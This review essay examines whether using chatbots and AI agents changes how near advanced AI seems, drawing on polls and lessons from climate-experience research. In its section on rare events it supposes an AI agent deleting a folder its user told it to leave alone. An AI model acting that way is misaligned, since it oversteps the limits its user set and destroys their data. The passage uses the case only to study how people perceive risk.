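# Does using AI tools make advanced AI seem nearer? What experience does to beliefs among the public and AI developers' staff

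## What it means for advanced AI to feel near

Advanced AI means artificial intelligence far more capable than today's tools, able to do most skilled mental work or make major discoveries on its own. Forecasts of when it will arrive vary widely, as do opinions on whether it is desirable. Until recently, most people could form a view only from news reports, films and what others told them. Chatbots, programs that answer in conversation, now let them draw on their own experience as well. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and in December 2026 it said the chatbot had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026).

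It is unclear how all this use affects people's expectations. Someone who watches a chatbot draft a legal letter in ten seconds may conclude that AI will soon be able to do a lawyer's whole job. Someone else, after a month of correcting the same chatbot's mistakes, may think of it as a better spellchecker. Gallup's poll *AI: Major Threat or Just the Next Tech Thing?* found US adults evenly split, with 49% calling AI one more technology that people will learn to use for their benefit and 49% calling it very different from earlier technologies and a threat. Among daily users of generative AI (programs that produce text, images or music), 71% chose the first description, compared with 35% of people who never use it. Using it may have calmed the daily users, or people who were already calm may have been quicker to take it up. Climate researchers have faced a similar puzzle for years, and have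 found that living through extreme weather shifts beliefs only modestly.

### Psychological distance

Psychologists call how far away something feels its psychological distance. *Climate Change From a Distance*, a paper on attitudes to global warming, traces the idea to Kurt Lewin, whose field theory explained behaviour partly by the distances a person perceives between themselves and other people, events and goals. *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (Trope and Liberman, 2010) sets out the version now in common use, which measures distance from the self, here and now, along four dimensions: time, place, social closeness and likelihood.

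All four kinds of distance apply to AI. AI that can run whole research projects feels closer in time to someone who expects it by 2029 than to someone who expects it in 2060. AI in the local hospital is closer in place than AI in a San Francisco laboratory. News that a program has taken over a translator's work means more when the translator is one's brother, because he is socially close. As for likelihood, some people are certain that advanced AI will arrive but don't know when, while others consider it as far-fetched as time travel. AI can also seem near in one way and distant in another, as when someone expects advanced AI by 2030 but believes that it will affect only programmers in California. Trope and Liberman argue that the four distances are related in the mind, so a change in one might carry over to the rest, but researchers have to test whether using a chatbot at home makes advanced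 AI by 2030 seem more plausible.

Their construal level theory also holds that people picture things more abstractly the further those things are from direct experience. A year before a friend's wedding, people might think of it as a celebration of love, but the day before, they think about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel. The theory implies that people who think advanced AI is remote will picture it in broad terms such as "progress" or "doom", while people who think it is close will consider practical questions, such as who will check the payroll.

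The largest test of the theory found little support for it. In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions to one of four experiments, each of which varied one kind of distance, and used a standard questionnaire to measure how abstractly they thought about actions. The original studies had found effects of 0.92 standard deviations for time and 0.55 for place. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread, and an effect of 0.2 usually counts as small.) The new study found effects of 0.08 for time, 0.04 for place and 0.03 for likelihood. Social distance had an effect of -0.27, in the opposite direction from the theory's prediction, but this disappeared once the team accounted for differences in how pleasant the answers sounded. The participants were young,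 with an average age under 22, and the team relied on one questionnaire because four others had failed its checks. The team also didn't test whether distance changes what people decide or do. Still, with effects this small, it would be unwise to assume that making AI feel closer makes people think about it more concretely. The four distances remain useful for describing what "near" can mean, whether or not the theory is right.

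Experiments can also change how near a risk feels. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes two experiments in which an AI tool gave each participant a personalised simulation of a long-term risk, one concerning science funding and the other satellite cybersecurity. The tool raised felt closeness by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations compared with an expert-written description, and by 0.80 and 0.90 compared with writing about an unrelated topic. The effect on policy attitudes was less consistent. Against the same two comparisons, attitudes moved by 0.54 and 0.67 for satellites but by only 0.16 and 0.10 for science funding, and the 0.10 could have been due to chance. Some participants in the satellite study said they had noticed how much of their ordinary day, including payments and navigation, depended on satellites, which could plausibly make a distant risk feel personal. However, participants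 imagined an event rather than living through one, and neither risk was about AI.

### Four beliefs that are easy to run together

Perceived nearness is how soon a person thinks advanced AI or its effects will arrive, and how close to their own life they think these will be. Perceived capability is what they think AI can do today. Expected pace is how fast they think it will improve, and perceived threat is how much harm they expect it to do to them or to society.

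Two invented people illustrate how expecting advanced AI soon differs from fearing it. Rosalind, a radiographer, expects it within three years and is eager for it because she thinks it will find treatments for the disease that killed her father. Piotr, a history teacher, expects it in thirty years and dreads it because his daughter will be in mid-career by then and he cannot see what work will be left for her. Both use the same free chatbot and rate it about as good as a bright intern, so they perceive the same capability, but Rosalind expects a much faster pace. A pollster who asked only "How worried are you about AI?" would learn that Piotr is worried and might wrongly infer that he thinks advanced AI is imminent.

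Rough arithmetic shows how capability, pace and nearness in time are related. Suppose a person puts today's AI at 40 on a scale where advanced AI is at 100. If they expect AI to gain 10 points a year, advanced AI is six years away, and at 20 points a year it is three. If they then use a chatbot, are impressed, and raise today's AI to 50, their date moves closer, unless they also decide that fluent writing was never the hard part and raise advanced AI to 110. Hardly anyone does this calculation, and few people would insist that progress is steady, but it shows why researchers cannot conclude from a rise in perceived capability alone that advanced AI feels nearer.

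US adults and staff at the AI developer Anthropic gave similar answers about current AI but different answers about its future. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that about a quarter of each group think current AI can design, run and publish a study as a qualified professional would, but 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. These figures come from an Italian news report on the paper, TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030*.

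People can also consider an AI outcome risky without expecting it to happen. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) had 1,100 people rate things AI might do within ten years by how much they expected each one and how risky they thought it was. Negative expectation scores mean "unlikely". The statement that AI destroys humanity scored -19.8% for expectation and 42.3% for risk, and the statement that AI makes political decisions scored -17.0% and 62.8%. A high risk score is therefore weak evidence that someone expects the event.

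Many poll questions mix the beliefs. Gallup's second option joined two claims, that AI is unlike earlier technologies and that it threatens people, so no option fit someone who thinks AI is unprecedented and wonderful. A Pew Research Center question about pace has a similar problem. In Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, about two-thirds said AI was advancing too quickly. That answer combines a judgement of speed with a complaint about it, so some of those people may think progress is fairly slow and want it slower still.

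People can see AI as a threat to society, to themselves, or to both. Four in ten of Pew's respondents expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 31% expected a negative effect on themselves. People can also feel both threatened and hopeful. In the first wave of a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, Anthropic (2026) found that 64% feared AI would cost jobs and 48% ranked curing diseases among their top three hopes for it. People also associate the word "AI" with different technologies. When Pew asked what technology came to mind first, about three in ten people named chatbots, and about one in ten named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*. Two people who give the same answer about "AI" may therefore be thinking of quite different machines.

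### What counts as direct experience

Direct experience is what a person learns by using AI or living through an event, rather than by reading or hearing about it. The amount people have ranges from almost none to a whole working life.

The lightest users put a few questions to a free chatbot, and asking one question in seven days is enough to be counted as a weekly user. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from a Chinese technology site, collects the figures OpenAI has disclosed, which rise from 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to 400 million in February 2025 and 1.2 billion by the autumn of 2026. Google reports about a billion monthly users for its Gemini app and Meta more than a billion for Meta AI, but monthly counts can't be compared directly with weekly ones, according to TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*. Adding the companies'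 counts together would be even more misleading, since many people use several chatbots.

Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* reports that 51% of U.S. adults don't use chatbots, 25% use them several times a week or less, and 24% use them daily. The daily users include 12% of adults who use chatbots several times a day and 4% who use them almost constantly.

Daily use of a paid chatbot gives people a different experience of AI, but it is harder to count. More than 100 million people have paid ChatGPT plans, or roughly one for every twelve weekly users. That total includes both personal subscriptions and seats bought by employers, which some employees may rarely use. *Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025) found in January 2025 that 20% of US users of language models (the systems behind chatbots) had a paid plan but only 4% paid for it themselves.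 The survey had 500 respondents, and the market has grown a great deal since. None of these figures shows how many people have a paid plan and use a chatbot every day. Payment matters because it determines which AI products a person gets to see. OpenAI sells its "dots" only on paid plans, and the $20-a-month plan has included them since December 2026.

Dots are agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks with many steps. Each one stays on, watches a user's email and calendar if allowed, browses websites on its own remote computer and can pay for things once the user confirms. People who hand over an afternoon's work and come back to find it done, or botched, learn something they couldn't learn from a question and answer. There is a hint of this in an Anthropic survey of about 9,700 users of Claude, its AI model. The New Indian Express reports in *Over 35% of AI users expect the technology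 to handle most of their work within a year* that those who delegated more expected AI to take on a larger share of their work in the coming year, and were also more optimistic about their pay and job security. Expecting more from AI soon went with feeling less threatened by it, as it does for Rosalind. However, the respondents had already chosen Claude, so the link may be due as much to who delegates as to the effects of delegating.

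Insiders, meaning employees of frontier AI developers, have the heaviest exposure to AI tools. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced.

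The group of people with no experience of AI may be smaller than figures on chatbot use suggest. Six in ten US adults read the AI summaries above search results, according to Gottfried and colleagues, so some of the 51% who never use a chatbot still read AI-written text most weeks.

### What use might do, and how a researcher could tell

There are four broad possibilities. Using AI tools could make advanced AI seem nearer, so that people give earlier dates for it or start to see its effects in their own jobs. It could make AI seem ordinary, like any other app with known faults, and therefore less alarming. Both could happen in the same person, who comes to expect great changes soon but is relaxed about them. Or use could leave these beliefs unchanged, because people had settled them long before on other grounds. The effect may also depend on the level of use. Six months of working with AI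 agents might change beliefs a good deal, even if asking a free tool ten questions does not.

A randomized experiment is the cleanest way to find out whether using AI tools changes people's beliefs. Researchers randomly choose who in a group gets an AI tool, then later ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average at the start, even in temperament and other traits that nobody measured. If their beliefs later differ, the tool is the likely cause. But experiments tend to be short, people in the comparison group can use a chatbot on their own, and researchers can't randomly assign people to spend five years working at an AI developer.

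In a panel, researchers ask the same people again after months or years. Comparing each person's answers over time can show whether their expected date for advanced AI moved before or after they began using AI. Lasting differences between people, such as a cheerful disposition, matter much less. But a person may take up a chatbot in the same month that a new model fills the news or their employer announces layoffs, and researchers cannot tell from the panel alone which of these changed their mind. People also drop out, and those who stay may differ from those who leave.

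A one-time survey shows how beliefs and habits go together at one moment, often in a sample large enough to represent a country. It can't show which came first. Selection, the problem that people who choose to use AI already differed from those who don't, is a serious worry here because six in ten of Pew's non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason for not using it. Gallup inferred from the gap between users and non-users in its survey that acceptance may follow as usage expands. Yet in Pew's survey, adults under 30 were more likely than older adults to expect AI to harm society and themselves, although younger adults use chatbots far more. Pollsters can adjust for differences such as age, education and income, but only those they asked about.

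## What living through extreme weather does to climate beliefs

For more than two decades, climate researchers have studied whether living through heatwaves, floods and storms makes people more convinced that the climate is changing, or more worried about it. Peter Howe, who studies climate opinion at Utah State University, told Matt Grossmann (2023), in the podcast *Don't expect extreme weather to spur climate policy change*, that policymakers and some physical scientists had assumed worsening weather would change people's minds and that governments would then act. Researchers have mostly found a weaker effect, and they have run into many of the problems that researchers studying AI use now face.

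### How large the effect is

In 2019 a team of reviewers surveyed the research on this subject. They searched Google Scholar for words such as "climate", "opinion", "weather" and "experience", and checked the first 25 pages of about 16,000 results, along with papers that cited the relevant ones or appeared in their references. They kept only peer-reviewed papers with original data relating weather to belief in climate change, worry about it or support for climate policy. That left 73 papers, the earliest from 2006, and 52 of them covered the United States.

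Of the 73 papers, 59 (81%) measured a direct effect of weather on opinion. That count doesn't show how large the effects were, and their size varied widely. The reviewers called the evidence mixed and the effect weak. Hot spells raised concern a little, and the rise faded once the weather cooled. Papers that combined drought, storms and temperature into a single index of extremes found no link with opinion, and the few that followed opinion over time found little or none. Researchers had also measured so many kinds of weather and opinion that the reviewers could not sensibly compare the results. The reviewers did argue that so many years of research would probably have revealed an effect as large as that of party affiliation on Americans' climate views.

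For temperature alone, researchers pooled 31 estimates from 17 papers, covering 82,952 people, and found that a rise of 1°C was associated with a 1.2% rise in worry about climate change. Suppose 600 of a town's 1,000 residents are worried on an ordinary July day. On a day one degree hotter, about seven more would be worried, or twelve if the figure means percentage points. A poll of 1,000 people in a large country would have a margin of error of about 30 people either way, too wide to detect a change that small. Even a heatwave eight degrees above normal would add fewer than sixty people on the first reading, if the relationship held that far.

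An early American estimate is similar in size. Plumer, in *Do Our Climate Beliefs Depend On The Local Weather?*, reports that every three degrees above the normal local temperature made Americans one percentage point more likely to agree that there is solid evidence of warming. If those are Fahrenheit degrees, the effect is about six more people in a thousand per degree Celsius, though this estimate is for belief rather than worry.

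*A meta-analysis of the relationship between climate change experience and climate change perception* (Xia, Ye and colleagues, 2022) covered floods, droughts, cyclones, wildfires and cold snaps as well as temperature, which may be too mild an experience to change people's minds. It pooled 302 effect sizes from 70 articles covering 351,378 people. The correlation between experience and climate perceptions was 0.098, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. At that level, experience is associated with about 1% of the variation in people's perceptions. Other ways of pooling the same data gave correlations of 0.054 to 0.063. The results also showed signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to print striking findings more readily than dull ones, so the true figure may be lower still. Floods, which might be expected to affect perceptions most, had a correlation of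 only 0.036.

The best recent evidence on the other side is Fabian Dablander's analysis of surveys of more than 128,000 people in 142 countries, described in the University of Amsterdam's *Extreme weather shapes climate change perceptions worldwide* (2025). People who had lived through a climate-related hazard in the previous five years were more likely than others in the same country to call climate change a very serious threat. According to the abstract of his preprint, *Climate hazard experience linked to increased climate risk perception worldwide*, the pattern held for all eleven types of hazard, and the effect of a heatwave was about as large as that of a university education.

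That comparison is less impressive than it sounds. *Meta-analyses of the determinants and outcomes of belief in climate change*, covering 25 polls and 171 academic studies across 56 nations, found that values, ideologies and worldviews predicted belief far better than education or experience of extreme weather. An effect can be consistent around the world and still be small compared with the effect of a person's politics. Dablander's data also appear to rest on what people remembered and reported, which matters a good deal.

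### Why the studies disagree

Some researchers ask people whether they have lived through unusual weather, while others use weather records. The 2019 reviewers found 32 papers that asked people, and 27 of them (84%) reported a link with climate opinion. Papers that used weather records were less consistent, and Xia and colleagues also found higher correlations where people reported their own experience. One likely reason is that people who already worry about climate change may remember the same summer as hotter than their neighbours do. *Enduring Extremes?*, which combined a representative sample of US adults with weather service records, found no link between beliefs and tornadoes, hurricanes or floods. Beliefs were linked to self-reported experience of drought and of the polar vortex, a mass of freezing Arctic air, but not to the recorded events.

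In *Local Warming*, Li, Johnson and Zaval (2011) asked Americans and Australians whether the day was warmer or cooler than usual. Those who thought it was warmer believed more in global warming, were more concerned about it and gave more money to a global-warming charity. How warm a day seems is partly a matter of opinion, but the researchers used a statistical technique to rule out some other explanations, so the weather itself probably had some effect.

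Recorded exposure has the opposite fault, because it counts many people as exposed who barely noticed anything. A flood can put a whole county into the data even if most of its homes stay dry. *Extreme weather experience and climate change opinion* (Howe, 2021) describes a Norwegian survey in which people whose own homes had flooded were more concerned about climate change, but people who had flooding only nearby were not. Across ten US communities hit by disasters, only people who reported personal harm were more supportive of climate policy. However, Xia and colleagues found lower correlations in studies of direct victims, who made up only 3.4% of their total. Howe adds that someone who has just lost a house to a wildfire is unlikely to answer a mailed questionnaire. It is still unclear how much disasters change their victims' minds.

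A few days of unusual heat tend to affect beliefs only briefly, while the pooled temperature estimates were larger for temperatures measured over longer periods. A US analysis of 348,500 survey responses from 1999 to 2017 found a small but robust rise in worry in states with warmer years. But people also get used to odd weather. Howe cites research finding that Americans on Twitter talked more about unusual temperatures at first, then stopped remarking on them as they became familiar. Gradual warming may raise concern even as people find each hot day less worth mentioning.

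Researchers also disagree because they ask about different things, and some beliefs change more easily than others. Cambridge Judge Business School describes a British study in which experiencing floods and heatwaves made people more likely to believe that climate change would affect the UK within 30 years. On average, it had no large effect on their concern or behaviour, although many heatwave summers in a row had a stronger effect.

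Behaviour can even change in ways that are worse for the climate. Howe told Grossmann about a study of Californians who lost power in 2019, when utilities shut it off to prevent wildfires. They were more likely than similar people who had kept their power to plan to buy a petrol generator, and less likely to plan to buy an electric car. They had learned that the electricity can go off, but their climate opinions were no different from the other group's. Votes are a partial exception. Support for climate measures on Californian ballots was five to six percentage points higher within five kilometres of a recent wildfire, a large effect by the standards of this research.

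Finally, surveys taken at a single time can confuse the effects of weather with regional differences in politics. If the conservative middle of the United States is having a cold spell while the more liberal coasts are hot, warm weather will be correlated with climate concern even if it changes nobody's mind. Panel surveys, which follow the same people over time, avoid this problem, and they have found the least evidence that weather changes beliefs. In one, monthly temperatures did not predict how Americans' views changed between 2008 and 2011, and a larger one covering 2010 to 2014 found minimal effects.

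Worldwide trends can show very little about how experience affects climate beliefs. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Experience of serious harm from severe weather increased from 2019 to 2021* reports that the share of people worldwide who had experienced such harm rose from 22% to 27%, while the share calling climate change a very serious threat stayed at 41%. These figures don't show that experience has no effect. Even if harm made a person ten percentage points more likely to see climate change as a very serious threat, which would be a big effect, the five-point rise in experience would raise the worldwide share by only half a point, too little for the poll to detect.

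### Linking the event to climate change

A flood can change what someone thinks about climate change only if they believe the two are connected. Researchers call a person's own judgement of what caused an event subjective attribution. In *The Role of Personal Experience and Prior Beliefs in Shaping Climate Change Perceptions*, Sambrook, Konstantinidis and colleagues (2021) describe early British research in which flood victims were no more concerned about climate change than other people. Many saw flooding as a separate issue and blamed local causes such as road resurfacing. After the severe British floods of 2013 and 2014, victims did see climate change as a greater threat, but only those who blamed it for the flooding supported action to limit it.

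Cologna, Meiler and colleagues ran the largest test of this idea in *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world* (2025). They surveyed 71,922 people in 68 countries about five climate policies, from carbon taxes to protecting forests, and asked how much they thought climate change had worsened six kinds of extreme weather in their own country. They also modelled the share of each country's population exposed to seven kinds of extreme event over the past few decades. People who blamed climate change more for the weather supported the policies more. For five of the seven kinds of event, exposure did not predict support. Support was higher in countries more exposed to wildfires and lower in those more exposed to heavy rain, but both links disappeared once the team controlled for land area and for how widely people in each country believed in climate change.

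The study has two weaknesses that make its results easy to overinterpret. It measured exposure for whole countries, so it could not show whether a particular respondent had ever been in a flood. It also took attribution and policy support from the same person's answers, and Cologna and colleagues accept that the cause may run the other way, with supporters of climate policy more ready to blame climate change for a storm. Attribution seems to matter, but the evidence does not show that it is strictly required. For floods, droughts and wildfires, exposure was more strongly linked to policy support among people who did not blame climate change, perhaps because those who did already supported climate policy and could not increase their support as much.

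### What people believed beforehand

Prior beliefs affect what people notice as well as how they explain it. Sambrook and colleagues cite a US survey of people whose home areas had a heatwave in 2010. Those who were doubtful or dismissive about climate change were 27% less likely to report that the summer had been warmer than normal. Howe concludes from research up to 2021 that extreme weather has mostly reinforced the views of people who were already concerned, and has rarely won over the unconcerned. The Californian wildfire vote fits this pattern, since the effect was strongest in Democratic-leaning areas and almost absent in Republican-leaning ones.

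Weather can push people who disagree about climate change further apart. Eos' *Unseasonable weather entrenches climate opinions* describes Bohr's analysis of polls from 2013 and 2014. On cooler days, people who didn't believe in climate change, most of them Republicans or conservatives, became surer that they were right. Among Democrats, both unusually warm and unusually cool days strengthened belief. If a cold snap can strengthen either view, experience shapes beliefs much less than it seems to.

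The usual explanation is motivated reasoning, in which people interpret evidence to fit the conclusion they already prefer. Sambrook and colleagues note that some researchers now doubt this and think people may be trying to get the right answer but trusting different sources. A farmer who distrusts climate scientists, for example, might hear from a vet he has known for thirty years that hot summers come in cycles. He may be weighing the evidence as carefully as his neighbour, who reads the scientists. Someone defending a conclusion will probably resist new evidence, whereas the farmer might listen if the vet changed her mind.

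Residents of Oklahoma noticed unusual seasonal temperatures and rainfall in spite of their political leanings. People's beliefs affect their memories of temperature more than their memories of rain, presumably because they connect "global warming" with heat and don't see rain as a political issue.

### How far weather resembles AI use

Brügger, Demski and Capstick (2021), in *How Personal Experience Affects Perception of and Decisions Related to Climate Change*, define an experience of climate change as something people detect with their own senses and notice, so merely living somewhere that has had a flood doesn't qualify. By that definition, using a chatbot is clearly an experience of AI, but it differs from living through a flood in ways that affect which climate findings apply to AI.

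Extreme weather harms people, whereas using an AI tool mostly benefits them. Brügger and colleagues confined their account to negative experiences because these signal that something is wrong and calls for action. Someone who gets a decent cover letter out of a chatbot receives no such warning. We therefore can't infer from the climate research even whether ordinary use will raise or lower perceived threat. It might well lower it, which would fit the calm of daily users in Gallup's poll. But AI does harm some people. An illustrator whose commissions dry up once her clients start generating their own pictures is closer to someone whose home has flooded, so the findings on personal damage are the relevant ones for her.

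People also have little control over the weather they experience. They choose where to live, but whether a given county has a hotter June than usual is close to random, and the better climate studies take advantage of this. With AI, people decide when to start, how much to use it and when to give up. Someone who finds a chatbot useless will probably soon stop using it, so a later survey counts them as a non-user, and the remaining users look more impressed than a random group would be. Selection is therefore a worse problem for AI than for weather. Some people do encounter AI without choosing to, for example through AI summaries above search results or an agent that an employer installs for a whole department. If a company gave its offices the same agent in random order, researchers could compare the offices that had it with those still waiting for it.

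The main difference is that a flood is an instance of what people fear, while a chatbot is only an early version of it. A family that has been flooded knows roughly what more floods would be like. Nobody has lived with advanced AI, so a chatbot's user has to guess both how fast AI will improve and what it will become. Two accountants might watch the same agent rebuild a spreadsheet in four minutes. One concludes that it will be doing her job in three years, and the other remembers that macros were already impressive in 1998. Like the flood victims who blamed the road resurfacing, he doesn't connect his experience to the larger change, so any shift in his opinion of the agent may not affect his view of AI in general.

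AI users have better evidence of a trend than people watching the weather. A cool summer can follow a hot one, and a person can't easily feel a trend of a fraction of a degree per decade. Someone who has used chatbots since 2022 has seen them improve a great deal, with few setbacks. That could change how fast they expect AI to advance more than one hot July could change their view of the climate. But people may get used to better chatbots just as they get used to odd weather. Brügger and colleagues also expect people to notice sudden events more readily than gradual ones, so the release of a strikingly better model might affect beliefs more than a year of small improvements. Many people also use a chatbot every day, whereas serious floods are rare, and people tend to give rare events little weight unless they happened recently.

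Prior beliefs probably affect how people interpret their experiences of AI too, though perhaps less than they do for climate. Americans have had decades to divide along party lines over global warming. Most people had never used a chatbot before the end of 2022, and if their views on AI are less settled, experience can change them more easily. This is a guess, and it could go out of date quickly if AI becomes a partisan issue.

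So researchers shouldn't assume that the correlation of about 0.1 applies to AI, or that more experience with AI brings more worry. But the finding that beliefs can change separately, as they did in the British study of floods and heatwaves, does apply. Researchers should also measure AI use from records where they can, since people's memories of how much they use a chatbot may be no more reliable than their memories of last summer's weather. It would also help to ask users what, if anything, they think a chatbot is an early version of. A small average effect would not rule out large changes among a few people with severe or prolonged experience.

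## Why use could make advanced AI seem nearer, or more ordinary

Psychologists were studying how experience changes people's sense of risk long before chatbots existed, and their theories suggest different effects of using AI. Regular use might make AI feel as unremarkable as email, or it might make advanced AI feel close. It's also possible that people's experience with today's tools doesn't change what they expect of future ones.

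### Learning the odds from experience

People choose differently when they learn about a risk from experience than when they read its odds. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues asked 100 students at the Technion in Haifa to choose between gambles. Half the students read the odds on a screen. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and clicked them as often as they liked, seeing one outcome each time, before picking one to play for real money. In one choice, one option always paid 3 points, while the other paid 4 points 80% of the time and otherwise nothing. The second option was worth slightly more on average, but only 36% of the students who read the odds chose it, compared with 88% of those who sampled the buttons. Across six such choices, the groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points.

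The readers chose as if the rare outcome were more likely than it was, and the clickers chose as if it were less likely. One reason is that a small sample usually contains too few rare events. The clickers made a median of 15 draws per choice, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its odds implied. When one button paid 32 points one time in ten, 18 of 25 students never saw the prize and so didn't know it existed. The clickers therefore gave too little weight to rare successes as well as rare failures.

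Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, uses this difference to explain why global warming worried the public so little. She draws an analogy with doctors and parents who disagree about the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, after which about one child in 14,000 has a seizure. Some parents read that figure and refuse the vaccine, while doctors, who remember thousands of children with no side effects, recommend it. Serious damage from climate change was still so rare in most places that ordinary Americans, like the doctors, had little in their own experience to alarm them. But Weber adds that people give recent events extra weight, so a rare event that has just happened worries them more than it should.

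Suppose that in one of every 1,000 sessions, an AI agent does something alarming, such as deleting a folder that its user told it to leave alone. If every session carries the same risk, about 82% of people who have each had 200 sessions (0.999^200) will never have seen this happen. They will probably think the agent safer than it is, while someone who lost a folder last week may think it more dangerous than it is. The average level of worry could be about right even if hardly any individual's was. Very heavy users can judge the risk better, since only about 5% of people with 3,000 sessions would never have seen the failure.

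The doctors have good reason to be calm, because the next dose of a vaccine carries the same risk as the last thousand. AI users can't assume this, because the next model will be a different product. If a danger arises only in systems far more capable than today's, it won't appear in present sessions, however many a person has had. Trouble-free use is therefore no evidence against that danger, although it may feel like evidence. Present sessions are informative only where today's tools have a milder form of the same fault.

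The gambling result may not apply to AI. The students played for two cents a point, and even the rarest outcome came up one time in 40, far more often than one in 1,000. Researchers also disagree about the cause. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, describe a suggestion by Fox and Hadar that people judge rare events fairly but meet too few of them in small samples. Barron and Ursino argue that people underweight rare events by more than this can explain. If Fox and Hadar are right, telling users the true failure rate should correct most of their overconfidence.

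People's choices can also differ from their stated beliefs. Sambrook and colleagues describe a gambling task in which people chose as if rare events hardly mattered but, when asked, overestimated how often those events happened. Similarly, someone might give an agent access to her inbox without hesitation, then tell a pollster that it could well do something terrible. The theory probably predicts what users let AI do better than it predicts what they say about AI in surveys.

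Weber argues that statistics about a delayed, abstract hazard produce little worry, and she uses this to explain public calm about climate change. So a non-user who has read that experts see some chance of an AI catastrophe may give it no more thought than a user does. Users should be noticeably calmer than non-users only if non-users have heard alarming things about AI, such as news stories about agents that went wrong.

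### Familiarity and visible limits

Habituation is the fading of a response to something that keeps happening. People who move in beside a railway line stop noticing the trains after a few weeks, and someone astonished by a chatbot's first poem in 2022 was probably not astonished by the hundredth. Habituation dulls both wonder and alarm, but it doesn't necessarily change what people believe. A chatbot user could stop being impressed and still expect advanced AI by 2030. A new kind of event can bring the response back, so worry might jump for a while after a striking release.

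People also tend to grow fonder of things they meet repeatedly, even if they learn nothing new about them. Psychologists call this the mere-exposure effect, and it might make AI seem less threatening without making advanced AI seem any further away. How much it matters depends on spillover, meaning how far a change of belief about one system carries over to AI in general. A person can be fond of the chatbot that helps with her Spanish homework and still distrust AI in hospitals.

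A third possibility is that people use a tool's limits to reassure themselves. In *Substance or Spectacle?*, a paper from the Phoenix Center, a US policy institute, Ford (2026) attributes this to motivated reasoning. A worker who has seen AI make mistakes may take them as proof that it can't do her job. On this account, the workers AI threatens most have the strongest motive, so they would discount their own risk most.

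Noticing faults is not necessarily a sign of bias, though. A literary translator who watches a chatbot ruin every joke in a novel has learned something true about it. Her reaction when the next model gets the jokes right is more revealing. If she decides that AI has moved closer to doing her work, she was weighing the evidence. She was probably looking for reassurance if she decides that jokes were never the hard part, and says the same about rhythm a year later. In that case, she would keep moving back her estimate of when advanced AI will arrive, however much the tools improved.

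### Memorable moments

In 1973 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they called the availability heuristic. As Ford summarises it, people give too much weight to vivid, recent or personal risks compared with abstract ones. Someone whose neighbour has just been burgled will probably overestimate the local burglary rate, even if it fell that year.

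Using AI can create this kind of memory. When a pollster asks whether AI will be able to do most skilled work, a tax adviser who has watched an agent finish a client's return in six minutes can picture that, while a colleague who has only read about agents has to imagine it. Ford argues that news coverage makes it easy to picture workers in general losing their jobs, but that few workers can picture how AI would affect their own tasks until they use it. His survey evidence on US workers fits this account better than the idea that users reassure themselves.

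The effect of use depends on which experiences people remember. A stunning success should make advanced AI seem nearer. An agent that emails the wrong client should make AI seem more threatening, but might also make advanced AI seem further off because the agent looked incompetent. This is consistent with the finding that experience leads people to underweight rare events, if they do so mainly when they have not met the event recently. Experience could then relax most users and alarm the few who have recently seen a serious failure.

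People who have never used AI also have vivid images of it, many from films. If someone first thinks of *The Terminator*, a month of asking a chatbot for recipes may bring a more ordinary example to mind instead. In that case, availability would lower perceived threat. To predict the effect of use, researchers need to know what people pictured beforehand.

### Seeing a level and seeing a trend

A person who tries a chatbot once learns roughly how good it is that day. Someone who has used several versions has also seen how fast they improve, which bears directly on how fast they expect AI to advance. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures this improvement with a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person, and the tasks are mostly in software and research. In its January table, METR (2026) gave Anthropic's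 Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, a horizon of 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a horizon of 320 minutes.

Three hypothetical programmers show what difference this could make. Ines tried Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it came out and gave up on it for good. Tom first used AI when Claude Opus 4.5 came out. Wanda used both models. Suppose each judged the models as accurately as METR did, and someone asks them when AI will have a 50% chance of completing a 40-hour job.

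Wanda has seen the horizon grow 5.3-fold in nine months, doubling every 3.7 months. A 40-hour job is 7.5 times longer than 320 minutes, or almost three more doublings, so she would expect AI to manage one by October 2026. Tom has no trend of his own, but if he used the doubling time of about seven months that METR measured for 2019 to 2025, he would say August 2027. Ines, starting from 60 minutes with the same doubling time, would say spring 2028. Tom's date is nearly ten months later than Wanda's because she has seen AI improve faster than he assumes, though they agree about what it can do now. Ines assumes the same pace as Tom, but her idea of AI is out of date, which makes her date about eight months later than his.

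METR's estimates are less exact than the arithmetic suggests. Their error ranges were 32 to 106 minutes for the earlier model and 170 to 729 minutes for the later one. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. If Claude Opus 4.5 lost the full 20% and the earlier model lost nothing, Wanda's date would slip to January 2027. The trend is more certain than any one model's score, however. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but consistently overestimating or underestimating the human times could make individual horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter.

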